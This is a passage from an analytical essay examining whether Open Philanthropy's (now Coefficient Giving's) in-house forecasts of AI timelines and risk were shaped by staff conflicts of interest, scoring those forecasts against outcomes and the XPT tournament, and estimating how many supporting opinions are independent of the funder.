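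The post is less informative about his freedom to criticise Open Philanthropy. He discusses several complaints about Anthropic, including its past use of secret non-disparagement agreements and changes that critics say weakened its safety policy, but he says that Open Philanthropy "has many flaws" without naming any. Gratitude or confidentiality could easily explain this. He had also led the team, and his estimate of the risk rose while he was there, so he probably had little chance to learn what happens to a researcher who decides that the AI budget is too big.

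Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic in advance that the company must approve what he writes about his work there, but that he can publish freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he isn't speaking for it. He recognises that informal social pressure could restrict him anyway, and that people absorb the views around them. Researchers at a foundation face both risks too. He doesn't describe any equivalent terms at Open Philanthropy, and a reader of in-house research would want to see them.

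He also disclosed that he already held shares in various listed companies whose value tends to move with AI, but not how much they were worth or when he bought them. The funder's conflict-of-interest policy is designed to handle this sort of private interest. In the discussion under Carlsmith's post, one Anthropic employee thought that equity had a tiny effect on their judgement compared with their social surroundings, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of knowing things outsiders don't. Another reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Both could be right, but the social influences the employee described are more worrying for a foundation than equity, because it can't ban them as it can shareholdings.

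### Karnofsky's marriage

Karnofsky, who set up the worldview team, is married to Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing to list on the stock market, names her as a co-founder, president and chair of the board. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each co-founder holds about 240 million shares, worth around $14 billion. If she gives away 80% of hers, as the co-founders have said they will, she will keep about $2.8 billion. Karnofsky has also disclosed that she owned shares in OpenAI, where she used to work.

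Karnofsky's relationship with Daniela Amodei began long before the Anthropic fortune. When he left Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz thanked her for luring him to San Francisco some fourteen years earlier, when he first met Moskovitz and Tuna. Cotra's draft report on AI timelines came out before Anthropic existed, but from the company's founding in 2021, Karnofsky, who oversaw the funder's AI research, was married to Anthropic's president.

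Karnofsky gave this as part of his reason for leaving. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he explained that he no longer did much grantmaking, but that confusion about this was a serious problem because he used to oversee it. He thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage. According to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, he had helped run the organisation until July 2023 and kept his board seat "at least for the time being". In January 2025 he joined Anthropic's technical staff to work on safety strategy, Fortune reported the following month.

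His announcement doesn't list any specific decisions he had withdrawn from. Even a complete list of recusals from grants wouldn't be enough to show independence, because a manager who stays out of every decision about Anthropic can still shape a report on how dangerous AI companies are in general. If his board seat overlapped with his job at Anthropic, the overlap would matter more than the job itself, because he would have owed duties to both organisations at once.

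It is less obvious which way the tie would push a forecast. Karnofsky has argued that nearly everything he advocates would lower the value of his wife's shares, if it affected them at all. That is plausible for strict regulation, but less relevant to forecasts that AI will arrive soon and transform the economy, which are good news for anyone with a stake in an AI company. He was open about the marriage, so readers can at least adjust for it themselves.

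### Where the authors went

| Author | Left the staff | Next job |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | April 2024 | Visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, then Anthropic from January 2025 |
| Davidson | Early 2025 | Forethought, a research non-profit |
| Cotra | 2025 | METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do |
| Carlsmith | October 2025 | Anthropic |

Carlsmith said Anthropic might be the best place for him to help, though he wasn't sure. Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* says he now writes the constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how Anthropic's model should behave. Cotra wanted to study fewer questions in more depth, and tried out METR before joining. METR's *Ajeya Cotra* says she now assesses the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Carlsmith also mentions Davidson's move and says their colleague Lukas Finnveden went to Redwood Research. Karnofsky discussed his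 job in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

This table is weak evidence that the researchers were writing for their next employers, because a researcher who honestly concludes that AI is the most important problem in the world will usually go on to work on it. Suppose that 80% of researchers who wrote honest reports would take their next job in the field, compared with 85% of those who slanted their work. Learning that someone took such a job would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.80, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence of slanting. The dates also matter, since Carlsmith drafted his report on power-seeking AI more than four years before he joined Anthropic.

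The prospect of a later job, by contrast, has grown. An analyst who joins a rebuilt research team today can see that two of the four main authors went to Anthropic. A commenter on Carlsmith's move said the company offers mid-level engineers and researchers around $550,000 a year, although Carlsmith's role may be paid differently. The analyst might hesitate to write that Anthropic in particular should stop. Carlsmith's experience is mildly reassuring, since he published his criticisms less than two weeks before he was due to start.

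A researcher's outside tie during the work deserves more attention than a job taken afterward. Redwood Research's *Ajeya Cotra* listed her as a board member while she led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical AI safety, the field in which Redwood works. Her colleagues may have handled any grants to Redwood, and a public note would have been an easy way to disclose that.

### Hiring believers or pressing staff

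Staff researchers may agree with their funder because it hired people who already shared its views, or because it pressured them. If it hired people who already agreed, each report still honestly states what its author thinks, but the team's average view is a poor guide to what experts in general think. If it pressured them, readers also have reason to doubt that each report states its author's real view.

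| Evidence | If the funder hired believers | If it pressed staff | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views at hiring and later | Close to the employer's view from the start | Mixed at first, then moving towards the employer's view | Only if the researcher published views before joining |
| Unpublished drafts | Conclusions change little, or in both directions | Conclusions move towards the employer's view, or unwelcome drafts stall | No |
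| Dissenting reports | Rare, but the funder publishes them and their authors do as well as anyone | The funder shelves them, or their authors lose influence | Publication and job titles, but not the reasons behind them |

The first row needs a comparison group, because AI has advanced so quickly that almost everybody's views have moved. Suppose a funder's researchers put the risk at 5% when they joined and 12% three years later. If similar people outside went from 5% to 11% over the same period, pressure can explain very little of the change. If the outsiders only reached 6%, six points remain unexplained. The staff might still have heard better arguments, so the comparison can raise a suspicion but can't prove it.

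Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled in this way. But the superforecasters who reviewed his report are a poor comparison group because their direct estimates of the risk rose between rounds, while the risk implied by their answers on the six premises fell.

There is also no clear example for the third row. Carlsmith published a 5% estimate and went on to lead the team, which is a good sign, but 5% was high enough to support a large AI programme. None of the main reports he lists made a case for spending less on AI. People who expected to reach that conclusion may never have applied, or may have applied and changed their minds for good reasons.

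According to Forethought, the worldview team no longer exists, so it is too late to record what its members believed on their first day. Coefficient Giving could easily do this for the next team by asking each new researcher to write down a few probabilities on arrival. It would then publish them, anonymously if necessary, alongside the same people's estimates from a few years later.

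## Check the forecasts against outcomes

A reader can look for bias without knowing anyone's motives by checking which way the forecasts were wrong. If a funder's interest in a large AI programme inflated its forecasts, they should tend to put AI's arrival too early or its dangers too high. Honest forecasters also make mistakes, but there is no reason to expect their mistakes to favour their employer.

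One error is only weak evidence about whether the funder's interest inflated a forecast. Suppose honest teams predict too late a date half the time, and teams with inflated forecasts do so a quarter of the time. A date that turns out too late then halves the odds that the forecast was inflated (a likelihood ratio of 0.25 / 0.50). A reader who had put the chance of inflation at 40% should lower it to 25%.

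Comparing forecasts with outcomes can also fail to reveal a bias if a larger error hides it. Suppose an honest analyst would have predicted transformative AI in 2060, the funder's interest led its staff to predict 2050 instead, and it arrives in 2035. The published date is 15 years too late, even though the bias made it earlier. It therefore helps to compare the staff's forecasts with those that disinterested people made at about the same time, as well as with the outcome.

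### Cotra's dates

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050. In 2022 she raised the chance for 2036 to 35% and moved the 50% date to about 2040. She had come to think that automating most AI research would be enough to transform the world, a less demanding threshold than automating almost everything a remote worker does. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

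AI has since advanced faster than either set of numbers implied. In August 2026 Cotra reported in *Hurtling through 2026*, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that several AI systems had earned perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. She also reported that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, though none could yet organise a wedding for 100 guests. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judged the 2020 report's central date about twenty years too late. This error appears to count against the suspicion that Open Philanthropy's interest in a large AI programme made the forecast date too early.

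Alexander traces most of the error to one number. Cotra's model depends on "effective compute", the computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. She and Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Later data from the research group Epoch put the growth at 10.7-fold. The model had to cover roughly twelve factors of ten between the largest training run of 2020 and transformative AI. At constant growth, that would take

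at 3.6-fold a year: 12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

at 10.7-fold a year: 12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation. They underestimated progress in algorithms, expecting efficiency to improve by about 30% a year when it improved by about 200%. Cotra's main source had found that the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition task halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because she thought progress on narrow, well-defined tasks might exaggerate progress towards transformative AI. She also told readers that she had researched this part of the model least.

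Cotra's choice is better evidence about bias than the date itself, because the data left her free to choose differently. An analyst who wanted an early date could have used the published rate unchanged and cited a respectable paper for it. Cotra adjusted the rate in a way that made the date later. Either ordinary caution or a fear of looking alarmist would explain this.

### Why the date cannot be fully scored yet

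Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Nothing like that has happened, and it may not happen by 2040 either. Her forecast also gave probabilities for a range of dates. The 2020 model gave about an 11% chance that training a transformative model would be affordable by 2032, so even an arrival that year would not strictly refute the forecast.

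A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. Cotra's two forecasts for 2036 would score as follows:

| Has transformative AI arrived by 2036? | 2020 forecast (15%) | 2022 forecast (35%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| No | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The 2022 forecast has the better expected score if the chance of arrival by 2036 is above 25%, and the 2020 forecast does if it is below. The recent pace of progress suggests that the chance is above 25%, but that judgment is itself a forecast. For now, readers can score the model only on what it predicted for years that have already passed, such as the growth in effective compute.

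### How other forecasters did

Forecasters with less at stake mostly expected even slower progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated the results. By the second year the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

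A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* made a similar comparison for spending. Cotra's 2020 report projected training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. In 2022, the superforecasters in FRI's XPT expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and did not expect a $300 million run until 2050. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, seems to have cost around $60 million.

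Cotra forecast AI sooner than these outsiders did, as we would expect if the funder's interest had biased her. But she was also more accurate, so the simplest explanation is that she understood the subject better.

People who worry about AI can also err in the other direction. In 2025, the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which AI progress took off in 2027. It later checked its predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

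Cotra's shorter-range forecasts have missed in both directions. In December 2024, while she still worked at Open Philanthropy, she registered forecasts for 2025 in a survey run by Sage, which also determined the outcomes. Cotra reported in January 2026 that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but badly underestimated revenue. She had expected the leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion, and Sage put it at $30.5 billion. By August 2026, AI was reaching the milestones in her 2026 forecasts 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She had also expected that by the end of that year the best AI would succeed at about half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours, but by early March she already thought that forecast was clearly too conservative. The sample is small, but her errors don't appear to have all served one purpose.

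When Cotra revised her dates in 2022, she named pressures in both directions. A large change would make her earlier report look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to move slowly. But most of her friends already believed in short timelines, and for many of them that belief justified their choice of career. She had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and very little that they were too early, although most economists and AI researchers would probably have said the opposite.

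A funder may also have acted on different timelines from the ones it published, which makes it harder to judge by its published forecasts. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky blames the organisation for promoting long timelines. One commenter replied that most of its AI safety money had targeted scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky supposed. Another recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that saying so would draw others into AI. These are individual recollections, and outsiders can't check the talk. If they are right, even a perfect score for the published reports would not show how good the beliefs behind the grants were.

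### The XPT

The XPT offers a broader test because many people answered the same questions. FRI ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly on particular threats. Participants began with their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. FRI gave prizes for accuracy and for good arguments. It couldn't wait until 2100 to award them, so it judged the long-range answers by how well participants predicted other people's forecasts. This method rewards people for knowing the consensus, even if the consensus is wrong.

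The two groups remained far apart on AI. A "catastrophe" here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' 12% comes from You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which also reports that neither side persuaded the other to change its long-term estimates much.

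By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. Four of the 38 questions concerned AI, and three of those were about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
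|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were closer, giving the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the other group did. But neither group was accurate, since even the experts gave each outcome less than a 50% chance.

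Their advantage also disappeared outside AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. On climate technology the experts did worse. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' error was larger. One explanation is that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. If so, the experts' better results on AI are partly due to luck.

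Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. A funder that wants to show skill at forecasting AI should therefore have to beat that formula, which is free to use and is not influenced by a stake in the answer.

### What participants complained about

Some participants thought the tournament was badly run, and several described it in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog. One, whom FRI apparently counted as a superforecaster, denied being one. This commenter said that only about a third of the group had joined the discussion, and that it was barely better than ordinary internet argument. Another said that people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions and should have given most of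 the time to a few central disagreements about AI.

Another participant, who dropped out early, complained that the questions were leading. The participant said that being asked when some 60 things would cause extinction, in slightly different ways, felt "a bit like a push poll", a survey designed to plant an opinion. The background material may also have influenced answers, because four of the seven earlier estimates of AI risk it listed were 5%. Wording did affect the general public, whose median estimate of existential risk dropped from 5% to 1 in 15 million when FRI presented the question differently.

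These flaws probably don't all bias the estimates in the same direction. Shallow debate would leave people close to their first opinions, whether high or low. Leading questions would mostly have raised the estimates, so they might explain part of the experts' 12% but can't explain why the superforecasters' estimates were so low. The complaints also come from a handful of people who chose to comment, and one participant remembered that the best discussions came late, after some others had given up.

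### Good forecasts of AI's abilities do not validate a risk estimate

A forecaster can be right that AI will advance quickly and wrong that it will kill people. A forecast of catastrophe also depends on whether developers can control the systems, how governments respond and how hard it would be to recover from a serious failure. A correct forecast about a mathematics benchmark provides very little evidence about any of these.

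The XPT data don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust either. FRI found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and how worried they were about long-term risks. Thirty-eight questions over three years may be too few to reveal a weak relationship, and the next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

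Even the final outcome would settle less than one might hope, because there is only one world to observe. Suppose that humanity reaches 2100 without an AI catastrophe. The experts had given that an 88% chance and the superforecasters about a 98% chance, so the likelihood ratio is

0.88 / 0.98 ≈ 0.9

After 78 years without a catastrophe, a reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right would give the experts a 47% chance, a drop of three percentage points. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, because the experts' forecast made it nearly six times as likely as the other group's did.

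The forecast may also change the outcome. If Open Philanthropy's warnings led to research that prevented a disaster, its high risk estimates would look mistaken because the research had succeeded. The funder could give this explanation after any decade without a disaster, whether or not it was true, so it would need separate evidence that the research made a difference.

Asking people in advance what would change their minds can connect near-term outcomes to long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in its 2023 collaboration between sceptics and people concerned about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The institute says participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their beliefs about the risk. A funder's staff could do the same before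 a budget decision, and outsiders could later check whether the staff updated their beliefs as they had said they would.

### Who keeps the score

Berger told Smith in September 2026 that the early AI bets had "aged really well", and that the world was now seeing what "my colleagues were predicting many years ago". He has a reasonable case, because Karnofsky published his 10% forecast for 2036 when few philanthropists took the subject seriously, and AI has advanced greatly since then.

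A grant can turn out well even if the forecast behind it was wrong. If transformative AI comes in 2032 instead of Cotra's 2050, safety research funded in 2016 may be worth more than the funder expected, because there was less time for anyone else to start. Cotra's error would then make the early grants look better. Karnofsky's forecast is also easy to defend whatever happens. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, the organisation can point to the warning, and if it doesn't, Karnofsky had allowed for up to a 90% chance of that.

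The choice of which predictions to recall gives the funder a second opportunity to favour itself, after the choice of which questions to study. Its claim to have no institutional view makes this easier. Suppose that five colleagues make different predictions and each has a 20% chance of being right by luck. If the predictions are independent, the chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

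If one of five colleagues forecasts correctly, the organisation can publicly credit that colleague and treat the other four forecasts as personal views. This can happen without dishonesty, because people naturally remember the colleague who was right.

Open Philanthropy's existing lists were not designed to give readers a success rate, which would require listing the failures as well. The organisation described its 2024 list as a selection of notable writings. It kept older pieces partly because some of their core insights were still relevant, and it mentioned Cotra's 2022 revision under further reading without giving the old or new dates. Staff compiled the list of biggest wins in preparation for the organisation's change of name. Both lists are normal things for an organisation to publish.

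In the March 2026 letter from Coefficient Giving, Berger acknowledged that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He also correctly cited FRI's finding that domain experts had predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately than superforecasters. He left out that the two groups were equally accurate overall and that accuracy had no clear connection with beliefs about risk. The omission is understandable because his passage was about the pace of AI, but a reader could easily conclude that FRI had discredited the forecasters who put the risk lowest.

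To keep a proper record, the funder would have to log its forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. For every forecast that informed a grant or a budget, including unpublished ones, staff would record the author, date, exact question and probability, and file the entry with an outside body the same day. They would add revisions as new entries and keep the old ones. Each question would need a deadline and a rule for deciding unclear cases.

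Outsiders would then judge what happened and publish the scores, counting forecasts that predicted events too soon or overstated the danger separately from those that erred the other way. They would also have to score other forecasters and a simple trend extrapolation on the same questions. Without that comparison, readers could not tell whether a poor result reflected bias or events that surprised everybody.

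Cotra's scoring of her own 2026 forecasts shows why the last step needs outsiders even when the author is honest. She used two AI models to help, and they gave different answers on whether AI could already organise a child's birthday party. She leaned towards the stricter answer and called the result unclear. She had also predicted that AI probably wouldn't write a paper fit for a leading mathematics journal. AI systems had produced the mathematics, but critics doubted that the systems could explain it well enough, and she decided that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit". She explained both decisions, and they are sensible. An organisation with a budget to defend would face similar choices on many of its questions.

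Most of the useful forecasts would have to be about the near future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and systematically tracking each forecaster's accuracy. If Open Philanthropy had kept such a record since 2019, outsiders could by now have scored dozens of its staff's forecasts. As it is, the earliest date in Cotra's 2022 revision is about 2026. She gave transformative AI only a 10% chance of arriving by then, so its failure to arrive would be almost no evidence against her forecast.

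## Count how many supporting opinions are independent of the funder

People who can't wait until 2070 to check a forecast often compare it with other experts' opinions. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%. A funder could cite this as 59 informed opinions in favour of a large AI programme. But people who read the same reports, attend the same summits and apply to the same foundation for grants may all be making the same mistake, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence than it seems.

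### How shared errors reduce the count

Averaging several forecasts helps because one person's error tends to cancel another's. Errors that everybody shares don't cancel, however many people take part.

Suppose that n forecasters are equally accurate, and that r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. If σ² is the variance of one forecaster's error, the variance of the error in the group's average is

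σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent forecasters would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasters with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 provide as much information as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more forecasters with the same correlation adds little information, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters, m, can never exceed 1 / r, which is 2 here.

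| Average correlation of errors (r) | 10 forecasters are worth | 59 forecasters are worth | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Suppose that one expert's opinion that the risk is large has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and that a reader starts with a 20% probability that the risk is large. Ten independent experts who agreed would have a combined ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which would raise the reader's probability to 94%. If the ten are worth only 1.8 independent experts, the ratio is roughly 2.1, and the reader should raise their probability only to 34%.

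The 0.5 is an assumption for illustration. To estimate r, a researcher could take questions with known answers, calculate each forecaster's errors, and correlate the errors of every pair. The XPT now has 38 such questions, though only four concern AI. The researcher would also need a comparison group, because nearly everyone underestimated recent progress in AI, including people with no connection to Open Philanthropy. If the correlation were 0.6 between Open Philanthropy grantees and 0.4 between similar people without grants, only the extra 0.2 could be due to the money, or to whatever led to the grants.

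That method doesn't work for forecasts about 2070 or 2100. For those, it may be more useful to check whether other people's forecasts change when a prominent forecaster changes hers. When Cotra brought her central date forward by about ten years in 2022, somebody could have compared the dates other people gave just before and just after. Those who also moved by ten years without examining her reasons were repeating her opinion.

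Readers who can tell which forecasters are close to the funder should give those forecasters less weight. Suppose five of ten forecasters are grantees whose errors correlate with each other's at 0.6, while every other pair's errors correlate at 0.2. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is 0.29, which makes the ten forecasts equivalent to 2.8 independent opinions. The five outsiders alone are also equivalent to 2.8, so adding the grantees at equal weight doesn't raise the total. Giving the grantees a quarter of the total weight would raise it to 3.1.

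### How one funder can spread an error

A funder that wants to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe can't choose its grantees by their results. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, explain that grantmakers have to use indirect signs of success, which depend on their views about what makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Early funders also lacked the usual signals of credibility, such as established university programmes. A grantmaker who expects AI systems to seek power will probably find a project on power-seeking more promising than one arguing that the worry is confused, so the sceptic may not get the grant even if nobody objects to scepticism.

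Researchers can also anticipate what a funder likes, especially if they have few other funders to ask. Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving probably employs a large share of these grantmakers, since it has 43 grants staff on AI-focused teams according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), even if the two counts use different definitions.

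A 2024 online discussion gives some direct evidence of caution among people close to the funder. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, complained about the effects of Good Ventures' decisions. Moskovitz trusted his account of how other people felt and accepted that there was "a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. Habryka wasn't a neutral witness, because he had lost Open Philanthropy's support for some of his projects. The discussion was about grants, and it doesn't show that anyone changed a forecast.

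People who never apply for a grant can also pick up the funder's errors by adopting its staff's published estimates. The best evidence is an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum said whose views on AI timelines they relied on most, second-most and third-most. The two most common answers, their own judgement and Cotra, each came up at least twice as often as any of the rest. Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano came next, well ahead of the remaining names. Giving more points to first choices than to third choices changed the order but not the general picture.

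So the most popular outside authority was an Open Philanthropy employee, and her manager was in the next group. The survey's organisers also grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report into an "Open Philanthropy" cluster, although they said it could have had many other names.

The survey's sample was small and anyone could respond, so it may not represent even the forums' users, let alone AI safety workers. The organisers didn't ask how much weight people gave to each authority, or why. The high number of people who said they relied on themselves is also doubtful, because having one's own view carries some prestige in these circles. One reader of the results suspected they had given that answer, but admitted that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had strongly influenced them. Others may have relied on someone who relied on Cotra. Both problems would make the survey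 understate her influence.

Relying on Cotra was reasonable, since few people had studied the question as carefully. But the formula gives the same result whether or not the deference was deserved. If ten people adopt her date because her report is the best one, their agreement still adds no evidence beyond the report itself.

It is harder to notice when someone borrows a forecast's method than when they borrow its date. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* gives the example of someone who spends 30 minutes putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and gets a median of 2030. That date looks like a second opinion because it differs from hers, but anyone who changed the other numbers and kept her rate of algorithmic progress would have inherited her largest known error. That error made AI seem further away, so the funder's influence on outside opinion doesn't necessarily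 favour a bigger AI budget.

### Coefficient Giving's share of the money

The best recent estimate, from adding up the funders in the November 2026 edition of Manifund's list, is that Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of AI safety philanthropy in 2025. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post last updated in January 2025, gives an older estimate for 2024.

| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | All funders counted | Share |
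|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $63.6 million | $111.2 million | 57% |
| 2025 | $409 million | $566 million | 72% |
| 2026 (expected) | $1 billion | $1.85 billion | 54% |

The figures don't show a reliable trend because the estimates count different things. The 2024 total covers research on risks from advanced AI and includes government science grants and an OpenAI grant programme. The 2025 total leaves out governments, AI companies' own safety teams and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also funds this field. Including these funders would reduce Coefficient Giving's share.

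Other problems with the 2025 estimate make the share look too small. The $409 million counts only grants listed publicly under two of Coefficient Giving's funds, and an earlier *AI safety funder bulletin* was compiled without a figure for Coefficient Giving's unlisted grants. Some money is also counted twice, once when Coefficient Giving donates it to another funder and again when that funder spends it.

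The 2026 estimate is less certain. Manifund describes Coefficient Giving's $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which include pandemics. If a quarter of it went to risks other than AI, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to about 47%. The total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June. If that $250 million were excluded and the full $1 billion went to AI, the share would be 62%.

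Coefficient Giving's recent grants include $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July 2026, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which presumably includes the $36 million grant of November 2025. It also committed $10 million to an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. With grants this large, the share of the money that comes from a funder can be very different from the share of commentators it supports. A hundred researchers on small stipends might affect the apparent consensus more than one organisation with $160 million.

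The other funders are also less independent of Coefficient Giving than a table listing them separately would suggest. Moskovitz became the second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026 and is providing $29 million of the $63 million the fund recommended in its main round. He is also backing Lightcone Commons, a new fund that Habryka announced in July. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants to individuals, got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

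Donors with no connection to Moskovitz may still take advice from the same staff. In its March letter, Coefficient Giving said that it had more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI governance and policy, said in late 2024 that these donors declined most of its recommendations, but that the groups it recommended often ended up getting funding from someone. A grantee with three donors may therefore have passed only one thorough assessment.

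Some newer funding is more independent. The Astralis Foundation, which planned to give around $100 million in 2026, pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. It also refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. That makes it unusual, since Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that even long-standing donors such as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, have much of their wealth tied to AI.

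Critics have produced larger totals. Fortune (2025) reported on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, who mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict AI regulation or a halt to AI development. She traced more than $1 billion in funding to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her work to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

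Weiss-Blatt's map is useful for finding connections, but her total combines everything that several donors had given to date, so it can't show what share one funder supplied in any year. No total can establish Sacks's claim either, because people who have never heard of these groups may distrust AI for their own reasons.

### Grants to outside forecasters

Some of the groups that readers would naturally use to check the funder's forecasts have also taken its money.

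| Group | Grants from Open Philanthropy | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | $6.3 million, recommended in December 2022 | Forecasting tournaments |
| Epoch | $188,558 for worldview investigations; $6.9 million in general support in April 2023 | Data on trends in AI |
| AI Impacts | $365,000 in general support in June 2022 | Surveys of AI researchers |

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* includes the AI Impacts grant in a 2022 list. Good Judgment's superforecasters were also under contract when they reviewed Carlsmith's report.

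These grants don't all weaken the evidence equally. Epoch's estimates of how much computation companies use are easier for outsiders to check than a probability of extinction, and one of them exposed the error in Cotra's model. AI Impacts' surveys report other researchers' opinions rather than its own, so the main concern is how it words the questions. Epoch's smaller grant deserves more attention because it was for "worldview investigations," the name of Open Philanthropy's own research on AI. Work done under that grant is closer to an extension of the in-house team than to an outside check on it.

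The XPT's low estimates of AI risk can count as independent of Open Philanthropy's $6.3 million grant, because participants gave their forecasts between June and October 2022, before Open Philanthropy recommended it. FRI's later work doesn't qualify, though a funder looking for agreement would have been unlikely to choose an institute that had just published those estimates.

### Is the field a monoculture?

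Critics say AI safety researchers think too much alike. Campos and Schiff cite an earlier description of the field as a "near-monoculture", but they attribute this partly to a culture of quantitative reasoning and openness to uncomfortable conclusions that formed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and LessWrong before Open Philanthropy started its AI programme. Open Philanthropy became the field's main grantmaker after 2016 and had given $330 million by 2023, which let it spread its strategic preferences through fellowships, conferences and new organisations.

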